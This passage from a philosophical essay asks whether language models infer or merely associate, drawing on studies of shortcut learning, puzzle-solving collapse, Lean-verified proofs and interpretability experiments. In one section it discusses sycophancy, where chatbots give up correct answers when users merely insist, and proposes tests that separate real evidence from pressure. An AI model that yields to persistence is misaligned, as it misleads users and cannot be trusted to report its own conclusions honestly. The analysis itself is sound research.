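This seems right about single inferences, but it doesn't quite refute the premise. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that anything irrational thinks, but deny that anything could be irrational nearly all the time. They say that if we can't find a single case in which something responds correctly to its evidence, it is better to suppose that it doesn't think than that it thinks so badly. To answer them, Gottlieb and colleagues need a thinker whose inferences are nearly all bad. A student who makes a mistake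 in a maths exercise isn't one, since she gets plenty of other things right.

### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues also make their own argument, which doesn't depend on that dispute. A thinker might make no inferences, good or bad, and so be neither rational nor irrational. Its thoughts would just trigger one another. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that if language models think, they probably think this way.

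Their test comes from the psychology of conditioning. A transition between two mental states is associative if extinction or counterconditioning can change it directly and rational considerations can't. Brain damage could also change it, but that doesn't count as direct because brain damage can disrupt any kind of transition. They then review the ways of changing a trained language model and argue that none is rational.

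One is further training on text. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It continues "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together, it will gradually shift to a word like "peacefully". They call this extinction, because "sleep" keeps appearing without "furiously".

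Another is fine-tuning with human ratings. A model trained on a lot of internet forum posts may tell users that their question is stupid. Raters give such answers low scores, and the training then makes them rarer. Gottlieb and colleagues think this resembles counterconditioning. A low score, like a bad feeling, discourages whatever led to it, and they think the comparison can hold even if the model feels nothing.

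Both comparisons are reasonable for their own examples, but they don't show that everything training changes is an association. A teacher's marks can improve a student's inferences as well as her manners, and many small adjustments could also create or remove a rule that applies to any premises. Looking at how far a change spreads would help. If further training on one report about a chilled pond also changed the model's answers about skating, frost and winter coats, in ways the report never mentioned, breaking one link between two words wouldn't explain it.

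Engineers can also change settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. The network gives every candidate a score s, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. With two candidates, the probability of the first is

p₁ = e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T))

where T is the temperature. If the scores are 2 and 1, the first candidate has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to wiring up someone's brain so that sums make her think of food. It affects what comes out but doesn't reveal how she thought beforehand. They are right to set it aside, and the formula gives a simpler reason, which is that the temperature only acts on scores the network has already computed.

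### Do beliefs have to be in the weights?

The remaining option is to talk to the model. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this is the difficult case, since we can give a model what look like reasons and watch it respond appropriately. They consider *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9. They grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association.

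The objection is that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. To respond rationally to "Baltimore is not in Texas", the model would have to make that fact its own motivating reason for no longer thinking that Baltimore is the Texan capital. On the main theories of motivating reasons, it could do this only by believing the fact. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, so a conversation that leaves the weights unchanged can't give it a new belief or a new reason.

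The weak step is the claim about where beliefs are stored. It is plausible for standing beliefs, which a person has even while thinking about something else, such as the belief that Paris is in France. But people also act on things they have in mind only briefly. A traveller hears that her train now leaves from platform 4, walks there, and has forgotten the number by evening. Hearing the announcement gave her a reason, and nobody would need a brain scan to agree that it did. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count both passing judgements and standing beliefs as thoughts.

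They could reply that the announcement probably changed the connections in her brain, at least for a while. Even if it did, we call the announcement her reason because it combined with her wish to catch the train to send her to platform 4, and would have stopped doing so if a second announcement had corrected it. If a sentence in a model's context plays the same part, it is hard to see why it should matter that the sentence isn't in the weights.

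Information given to a model can affect its conclusion even when its weights are fixed. If we tell one of two identical copies of a model about the chiller under the pond, and only that copy withdraws its conclusion about the weather, the weights can't explain the difference. The explanation must involve the sentence about the chiller and the activity it produced in the network. The fixed weights don't settle whether the model treated that sentence as a reason or an association caused the change.

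Some theories of inference would even lead us to expect fixed weights. A program that proves theorems by modus ponens keeps its rule fixed and its premises in temporary storage. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that inference requires a rule built into the system, and such a rule stays the same while the thoughts it applies to change. If a language model had such a rule, we would expect the rule to be in its weights and the premises in its context. This arrangement also resembles the one Shea thought a basic deep network lacked, in which a general procedure works on stored particulars.

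The argument about beliefs depends on whether "the model" means the underlying system or one of its many running copies. Gottlieb and colleagues mention this ambiguity in a footnote and hope that nothing depends on it. The underlying system learns nothing from a conversation, just as it keeps no record of having withdrawn its claim about a footbridge. But a single running copy, taken together with its conversation, gains the information about Baltimore.

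They also consider whether conversation could influence a model rationally in a less demanding way, by directing its attention. A network's "attention" is a calculation of how relevant each token is to the others. Siegel holds that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced conclusion makes someone dwell on the gaps in one candidate's CV. So we would have to know that the model infers before we could count this influence as rational. This is also a problem for their own argument, which depends on the claim that conversation does not change a model rationally. That claim remains unproven if we can't classify conversation without first knowing whether the model infers.

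Their view is partly right, though. A person who learned that bananas are really red would still know it next week, whereas a model will go back to saying they're yellow in its next conversation. But this looks like a limitation of memory, and a person who couldn't form lasting memories could still follow a whole argument.

### What in-context learning can show

The example with x and y is a weak test as it stands, because the answers go 3, 5, 7 and a model could get to 9 by adding two to the last one, without relating y to x. Asking for x = 10 instead separates the two methods, since adding two still gives 9 while the rule y = 2x + 1 gives 21.

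Even the right answer would only show that the model had picked up the rule, which a statistician's formula can also do. To bring the method closer to outcome devaluation, the experimenter could add that the instrument that measured y had been reading one unit too high. The examples in the context are unchanged, but they now support a different rule, y = 2x, so the answer for x = 10 should drop from 21 to 20. If she then said that she had been thinking of another instrument, the answer should return to 21. A model that only continues the pattern on the page should answer 21 throughout, because no example with the corrected values has appeared.

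A model may have learned to handle corrections from its training text, but people also learn this from others. Tests should check whether the skill works for new premises or only for familiar phrases.

The chiller is a useful check because the word is associated with cold. If "chiller" affects the model only through the words it usually appears with, mentioning one should make "cold" more likely. A model that instead withdraws its conclusion about the weather is going against that association. Hazing provides the same kind of evidence in people. This evidence doesn't rule out longer patterns in a model, such as a tendency to back down after any remark that begins "but actually", so an experimenter also needs comparison remarks.

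### Evidence and pressure

Chatbots often agree with users who merely insist, a tendency AI developers call *sycophancy*. Training on human ratings may encourage it, because people tend to like being agreed with. A model that says "You're right, I apologise" after hearing about the chiller may therefore be responding to the evidence or just to being contradicted, a problem that didn't arise in the tests with stones and leaves.

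Suppose a model has concluded from the frozen pond that it is cold out. The user could then send one of several messages.

| Message | Effect on the evidence | What the model should say |
|---|---|---|
| "There's a chiller under the pond." | Removes the support | It can't tell whether it is cold |
| "There's a bench beside the pond." | None | It is cold |
| "There's a chiller under the pond, but it broke last winter and nobody has fixed it." | None, on balance | It is cold |
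| "You're wrong. Think again." | Slight | Probably still that it is cold |

The bench serves the same purpose as the leaf. It is a new fact about the same pond, given in a sentence of the same form, and it should not change the model's conclusion. The broken chiller is harder to get right because the message introduces a defeater and then cancels it. A model that reacts to the word "chiller" will wrongly give up its conclusion. The third message also begins exactly like the first, so the model has to use the whole message.

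The last message counts for something, because people who object are sometimes right. Say the model is 90% sure of its answer, and that users object to 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. The odds that it is right then fall from 9 to 1 to

(9 × 0.3) : (1 × 0.8) = 2.7 : 0.8

or about 77%. It should be less confident but keep its answer. If the user says the same thing again without adding a reason, that is hardly new evidence, and the model should stay at about 77%. The chimpanzee experiments drew a similar line, since some of the second clues were new and others only repeated what the animal already knew. A model that holds out once and gives in at the third complaint is responding to persistence.

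The proportion of defeaters after which a model revises its answer is therefore a poor measure of responsiveness to reasons by itself. Suppose one model revises after 90% of defeaters and 80% of empty objections, while another revises after 70% and 10%. The first responds to more defeaters, but a general readiness to give in explains most of its revisions. The second shows much better evidence of responsiveness to reasons, because the gap between its two rates is 60 points, compared with 10 for the first. A model that never revised its answer would resist every empty objection but also ignore every defeater.

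In a small test, Muhammad told Claude Sonnet to assume a finding that conflicted with one of its premises. We would learn more from the test if it also included an irrelevant finding for comparison, because a model that kept its position coherent after a real conflict might have accommodated that one just as readily.

It also matters where the experimenter looks for the change. Balleine's rats first cut back on the action just before the sugar water, and only later on the action that came earlier. Similarly, a model might retract "it is cold out" because the user has just challenged it, but leave its earlier advice to wear a heavy coat unchanged. The experimenter could ask what the user should pack, without mentioning the pond or the weather. If the advice changes too, the model has done more than retract the sentence the user challenged.

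Since the training text may have included conversations like this one, an invented case would be a safer test. The experimenter could tell the model that a certain moss turns blue only in damp air, report that the moss in a cellar is blue, and then mention that a child has painted it.

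## Changing the cases and watching whether success survives

Any test of inference needs a precaution like the invented moss. A system may do well on familiar cases because it has a general method, or because it has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that usually goes with the right answer without making it right. As long as the feature and the right answer go together in the test, both kinds of system get the same score, however many cases there are.

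*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions a network that recognised monkeys well in ordinary photographs but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training photographs, guitars tended to appear with people and not monkeys.

Developers usually set aside part of their data and test the network on it. This exposes a network that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on that data. An *out-of-distribution* test uses cases that differ systematically from the training cases. As in the animal tests, the experimenter looks for cases where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, and keeps everything else familiar. If she changed the vocabulary too, a failure might only mean that the system didn't know the words.

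### Judges, actors and matching words

McCoy and colleagues studied *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if "The judge was paid by the actor" is true, then so is "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by accepting any second sentence whose words all appear in the first. But a network that only matched words would also accept "The actor paid the judge" after "The actor was paid by the judge", where it doesn't follow.

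The usual training set rarely penalized this shortcut. Among its roughly 393,000 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 in which the words matched and the second sentence followed from the first, but only 261 in which the words matched and the second sentence didn't follow. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence had a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could get these right by learning another shortcut about the word "not". Together, the two shortcuts could get as many as 2,291 of the 2,419 pairs right, or 95%.

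HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built, has 30,000 sentence pairs. Matching words gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. The sentences describe people such as doctors, lawyers and actors, any of whom could plausibly have done what the sentence says, so common sense about who does what doesn't help. Where an example depended on the grammar of a particular verb, the training set included that verb at least 50 times in each construction needed.

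The four networks tested on HANS included BERT, a 2018 language model that scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when matching words gave the right answer. When matching words gave the wrong answer, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would get 50%. BERT labelled every inference like the one from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge" as valid. An average over all of HANS would have been a little over 50%, which looks like guessing. Only the separate scores show that the networks were following a wrong rule.

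McCoy and colleagues also gave some of the pairs to people. Online workers got 76% right and did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so matching words doesn't explain their mistakes.

Despite these failures, such networks may be able to learn something better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, most of the networks did very well. But when they left valid passive sentences out of the added pairs and kept the invalid ones, BERT rejected every valid passive in the test. The extra training had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

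### Same rules, different problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses simple logic problems, which avoids a possible objection from defenders of BERT that English is messy and a few odd sentences prove little. Each problem in its collection, SimpleLogic, gives some facts and rules about Alice, and the task is to decide whether something else about her follows. For example, if Alice is kind and brave, anyone kind and brave is calm, and anyone calm is tidy, is Alice tidy?

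A simple method solves every such problem by going through the rules, adding any conclusion whose conditions are already on the list of facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. The first pass adds "calm" and the second adds "tidy", so the answer is yes, after two steps. The problems need up to six steps and have up to 120 rules.

Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand so that its first layer read the problem and each later layer made one pass through the rules. This version solved every problem, which showed that suitable weights exist. They then tried to produce such weights by training BERT on 560,000 examples.

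Some of the problems were generated by choosing facts and rules at random and then computing the answers. Others were generated by first deciding which things would be true of Alice and then choosing facts and rules to match. The same method solves both kinds of problem, but BERT's accuracy differed between them.

| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
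| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

One of the shortcuts was the number of rules. In SimpleLogic, adding a rule can create new conclusions but never remove one, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely the answer is yes. The answer was yes for 92.7% of the rules-first problems with 80 rules, compared with about half of those with 38. Zhang and colleagues removed most of this clue by discarding some examples, then retrained BERT. Its accuracy on six-step problems of the other type rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

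Many other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Removing several at once quickly becomes impractical. Balancing the answers for just one combination of three clues would have required over 55 times as many examples.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. It hadn't learned the general method, which works no matter how the problems were chosen. But the network trained on rules-first problems still scored 99.3% on two-step problems of the other type. It may have learned to follow short chains and used clues for the longer ones, a difference that a single verdict on whether it reasons would hide.

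BERT is now a very old model. It had to answer in one pass through its twelve layers, so the hand-built version could manage only ten steps. A model that writes out its steps can spread a longer chain over many passes. Networks also don't always learn the shortcut. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with the verb next to its subject still made the verb agree with the subject when other words came between them.

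We would learn less from testing a current model on HANS than we did from testing models on it in 2019. Its sentences and explanations of how they mislead have been public for years, so a model may have trained on both.

### Disks and boats

One way to get fresh problems is to use a puzzle that can be made larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and no disk may go on top of a smaller one. The rules and the method stay the same however many disks there are, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five need 31 and ten need 1,023.

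Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They had noticed that models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, though people did better, so the 2024 questions may have been in the training data.

The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell towards zero once there were more than about seven or eight. Near that point, they began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Supplying the method in the prompt made no difference. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Most models failed with only three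 pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped partway and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

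Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases, but replied that the models were already failing on possible ones. With eight disks, they noted, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. They also argued that the program proved little because textbook solutions were probably in the training data. That seems right, because Lawsen had replaced a task that is hard to carry out with one that models could easily do from memory.

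Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, it had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, while struggling with five pairs and a boat for three, so the size of a puzzle is a poor measure of how much reasoning it takes. A larger boat presumably lets the same few moves repeat until everyone is across, whereas a smaller one allows very few solutions.

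### What a collapse can show

A sharp fall in accuracy can come from occasional slips in a general method as well as from a shortcut that has stopped working. An example would be a solver that knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi, gets each move right 99% of the time, and never checks its work.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
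| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its highest-scoring token. The collapse remained, which means random token choice wasn't the cause. But even at temperature zero, a network can give the wrong move the highest score.

More recent models fail in much the same way, at least when they have to do everything in text. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy dropped suddenly as the puzzles got harder. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually, so they took the drops as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But the formula behind the table above, which they also give, predicts a sudden drop for any solver that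 makes occasional mistakes.

A more informative measure would be whether the model gets worse at each step as the problem grows. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures this with a problem designed to block shortcuts. The problem can be pictured as a lamp and twelve switches, where hidden rules control the lamp and each rule names three switches. In any one example only some of the rules apply, and the lamp is lit if an odd number of those rules have all three of their switches on. The model sees the rules found so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next rule.

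Say that in one example, four of the known rules that apply have all their switches on. Four is even, so if the lamp is lit, the new rule's three switches must be on as well. The model has to work this out for every example and then find which of the 220 possible rules fits. A program picked each rule at random, so the earlier rules don't help predict the next one. The examples look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the earlier rules.

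| Rules already known | Sol 5.6, text only | Opus 4.8, text only | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, since overtaken by newer models, did get worse at each step, but the steps also got longer. With 255 known rules, about half apply in each example, so finding one new rule takes about 4,000 small checks. When the models could write a program and have a computer do the checking, they were nearly always right. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models write a working program, then allowed them to read it but not run it. These models did no better than chance on the next rule, which suggests that their main difficulty was carrying out the method rather than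 finding it.

Shojaee and colleagues object to tests that allow tools. They argue that a student who uses software to solve an integral hasn't shown that she understands integration. But a student who wrote the software herself would have shown a good deal of understanding. They come close to accepting this, allowing that tools are informative when the program isn't already known and takes reasoning to develop. The lamp problem comes much closer to meeting those conditions than the Tower of Hanoi does.

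The difficulty at which models collapse also changes quickly. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models solved none of 200 very hard sudokus and none of 200 hard mazes in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the sudokus and 26% of the mazes in a sample of 50 each. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that made over a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, enough to solve it with twenty disks. So one model's collapse at eight disks doesn't show that a later model, or the same model used differently, would also fail there.

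### Proofs that nobody had written

The surest way to exclude a remembered answer is to use a problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

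Claude can't have remembered this proof, because no earlier proof existed. It also can't have succeeded by proving something that merely resembled the hypothesis, because the proof could be checked against an exact statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that people had already written that statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

The Jacobian conjecture illustrates the same point with a much shorter answer. It said that a rule built from polynomials can be undone by another such rule whenever its *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much the rule stretches a small area near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. For example, the rule that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the rule that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

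By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check the counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the rule sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), notes that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians would probably not have kept treating the question as open if such a short answer had already been published.

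The models surely used known techniques, as mathematicians do. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that the smaller results people add to Lean's library remain available for others to build on. A sceptic can still say that the models interpolated, combining techniques from proofs they had seen. But interpolation was supposed to explain why models would fail on problems unlike their training examples. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as similar enough to earlier proofs, it is unclear what the sceptic thinks models can't do.

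Unlike the results from HANS and SimpleLogic, these are successes on chosen problems, with no count of the problems on which the same models failed. They show what the models can do with help, but not how often they would do it.

### Proposing and checking

Lean supplied some of that help. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model proposes a good step half the time. Its chance of completing the proof without a checker is about one in 10³⁰¹. If a checker rejects every bad step, the model needs about 2,000 proposals to finish. So a system can produce a flawless proof even if its model often makes mistakes.

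Lean's checking can't explain the success on its own, because Lean only rejects invalid steps, and most valid steps lead nowhere. It would accept "1 = 1", "2 = 2" and so on forever. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar when they had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without ever finishing. Something has to choose the steps that lead towards the goal, and Tao's remark about brute force suggests that whatever chose them for the Jacobian counterexample did far better than chance.

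Alpöge did part of that work in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't tell from the finished proof how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the same model comparable problems with and without a mathematician's guidance.

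A doctoral student is in a similar position. Her supervisor suggests an approach, she tries many steps that fail, and referees check the result. We would still say that she inferred her conclusions, because she found steps supported by earlier ones and built on them. If a model finds such steps, its dependence on a guide and a checker isn't a good reason to deny that it infers.

We would divide this credit differently under different standards for inference. Lean's checker comes closer to meeting Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard than anyone has shown the model does, but it can't tell a promising step from a pointless one. Alpöge clearly meets Boghossian's taking condition. Whether Claude did anything comparable depends on how it arrived at its proposals, which we can't tell from the fact that the proof is correct.

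### Soup on the table

People, like models, are sensitive to a problem's wording and subject matter, though critics often treat this sensitivity in a model as a sign that it only matches patterns. In a well-known task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, but most people miss the 7. They do much better on a version with the same logic, in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards show what four people are drinking or how old they are.

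Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday situations. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everybody gets this right. But if the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, many people still choose "warmer", and so do many models. In another, something is north of Ali and he turns around. It is still north of him, and people got this right 64% of the time for distant things such as cities and 58% for nearby things such as paintings.

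People averaged 71% overall. The model whose answers best matched theirs, the small gemma-4-12b, averaged 61% and found mostly the same categories hard. When people in a second group again saw the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and sometimes defended them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on patterns in everyday reasoning.

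Some of these mistakes may be more sensible than they look. A listener can reasonably wonder why anyone would mention the stove if it had nothing to do with the soup. Someone who answers "warmer" for that reason is inferring from how people tell stories, rather than only matching "stove" with "warm". Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the questions are somewhat ambiguous.

The comparison undermines the argument that a model can't infer if changing a painting to a city affects its answer, since the same argument would show that people can't infer either. The comparison also fits Buckner's view that inference can consist in judging how similar a situation is to familiar ones.

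A network's failure can't always be excused as a mistake people make too. On HANS, people wrongly accepted some inferences and wrongly rejected others, while the networks accepted almost every sentence pair whose words matched. Models can also reason well without reasoning like people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% on the everyday questions, well above the human average, and their answers matched people's less closely.

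Similar mistakes could also come from different processes, so Studdiford and Lupyan altered the activity of units inside the models. They found that the units sensitive to content contributed most to making the answers human-like. Researchers can't get this kind of evidence, like the circuit they have traced for syllogisms, from answers alone.

A model that makes the same mistakes as people is in one way worse for the hospital than a model that makes different ones. If a quirk of the new scanner looks like a tumour to both the network and the doctor, the doctor's second opinion won't catch the mistake.

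## Examining the steps inside a network

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in the hospital's network while it processes a scan, change some of that activity, and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can't do this as precisely with a doctor or a chimpanzee.

### Finding a state and changing it

*Decoding* means working out what information a network's activity carries. Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a much simpler program that they train on recordings of the activity. For the hospital's network, they could train a probe to tell from one layer's activity which scanner took each image. If the probe also succeeds on new images, the layer carries information about the scanner. The network might still not use that information, just as a doctor's handwriting may show that she is left-handed even though that doesn't affect her diagnoses.

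Researchers can determine whether the network uses the information by causal intervention. They change an internal state and see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If they remove only the information about the scanner and the diagnoses change, the network was relying on that information.

Millière and Buckner treat these as tests of two conditions that a state must meet to represent something. They add that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong, which also matters for inference because a premise can be false. Suppose a language model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If a probe finds "plural" in the model's activity, and changing that state to "singular" makes the model write "is", we have some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject as plural and that this caused the wrong verb.

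A state can pass all these tests without being a premise. The thought of salt represents salt and causes the thought of pepper, but nobody infers pepper from salt. What a premise supports depends on the other premises. "The pond is frozen" supports "it is cold out" only alongside the belief that ponds freeze only when it is cold, and with different background beliefs it would support something else. So an experimenter should also check whether a state's effect depends, in the right way, on the other information the network has.

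### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to connect Dallas directly with Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step.

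Single units are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million *features*. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most, and grouped related ones by hand. Their "Texas" group, for example, contains features for several contexts involving the state.

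Tracing the influence of each group on the others gave this picture:

1. The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
2. The "capital" features activate features that make the name of some capital more likely.
3. These features and the "Texas" features together make "Austin" more likely.

The substitute doesn't reproduce the network exactly, so this was only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the model itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model then gave other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. Suppressing "capital" left the "Texas" features largely unchanged but made "Texas" the most likely next word.

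They also replaced the "Texas" features with features taken from similar prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results:

| Features in place of "Texas" | Most likely next word | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | Austin | 98% |
| California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Beijing | 66% |
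| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate state. The last three swaps needed the new features at eight times their original activity instead of twice. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

In the suppression experiment, the "Texas" features stayed active but no longer led to "Austin" once the model had lost the request for a capital. The answer therefore depended on the combination of the two, as it would if the model were using "Dallas is in Texas" as a premise. This makes it less plausible that a state alone triggers its capital, as "California" might trigger "Sacramento". However, the model could also have learned a link from the pair "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A person reasoning in steps would use a second premise, that Austin is the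 capital of Texas, and these experiments don't identify any internal state that serves as that premise.

Both steps therefore look content-specific, so they would fail if we used Shea's distinction as a strict standard. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also want to see the missing premise. The path fits more easily into Laukaityte and Colombo's inclusive account, since we can judge each step as better or worse. We could learn more by telling the model that Texas has moved its capital to Waco. If it answered "Waco" while still using the "Texas" features, a fixed link from Texas to Austin couldn't explain the answer.

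The model also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step path. Similarly, a person can believe something both because she worked it out and because she remembers being told. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel for almost every prompt, so finding a path that looks like inference doesn't mean that the answer depended on that path alone.

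Nobody knows what share of such questions the model answers in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues say it "routinely" uses intermediate steps, but they don't give a rate. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. That figure measures how often the method worked, not how often the model used intermediate steps.

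The method also left out part of the computation. Language models of this kind have *attention heads*, components that move information from one word's position to another's. The analysis of the Dallas prompt took these movements as given, so it couldn't explain why particular information moved to a particular position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain these movements.

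Another example is evidence that language models can reason from effects to a likely cause, which Floridi and colleagues deny. When a prompt described a patient's symptoms, the model activated features for diagnoses that could be causing them and used those features to choose a follow-up question about further symptoms. It did this without writing the diagnoses down.

### Following a chain of equations

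A network trained from scratch lets researchers see how a mechanism develops. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, gave a small network short programs like this one:

- k = 2
- b = 7
- j = k
- t = b
- w = j

*Variable binding* means keeping track of which value belongs to which name. To find the value of w, the network has to go from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2, ignoring b and t. The real programs had 16 such lines and a question whose answer could be up to four steps away. The network trained on 450,000 of these programs and passed through three stages.

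| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | About 12% | Answered with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rose to 56% | Mostly gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rose from 56% to over 99.9% | Followed the chain |

The network's habit in the middle stage worked fairly well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. A network that followed chains but often made mistakes could also have reached 56% accuracy. Checking where in the program the right answers came from helped distinguish these explanations.

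To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues copied a program and changed the number that started the chain in the copy. They ran the network on both programs, then replaced the activity at one position in the original's run with the activity from the copy's run. If the answer changed to the new number, that position had been carrying the number at that stage.

In a program with the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the number appeared at the "8", then in later layers at the "b" on the right of the second line, and in still later layers at the "q" on the right of the third. The network reused one attention head from the second step in the third. It also kept numbers and names in separate parts of its activity. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

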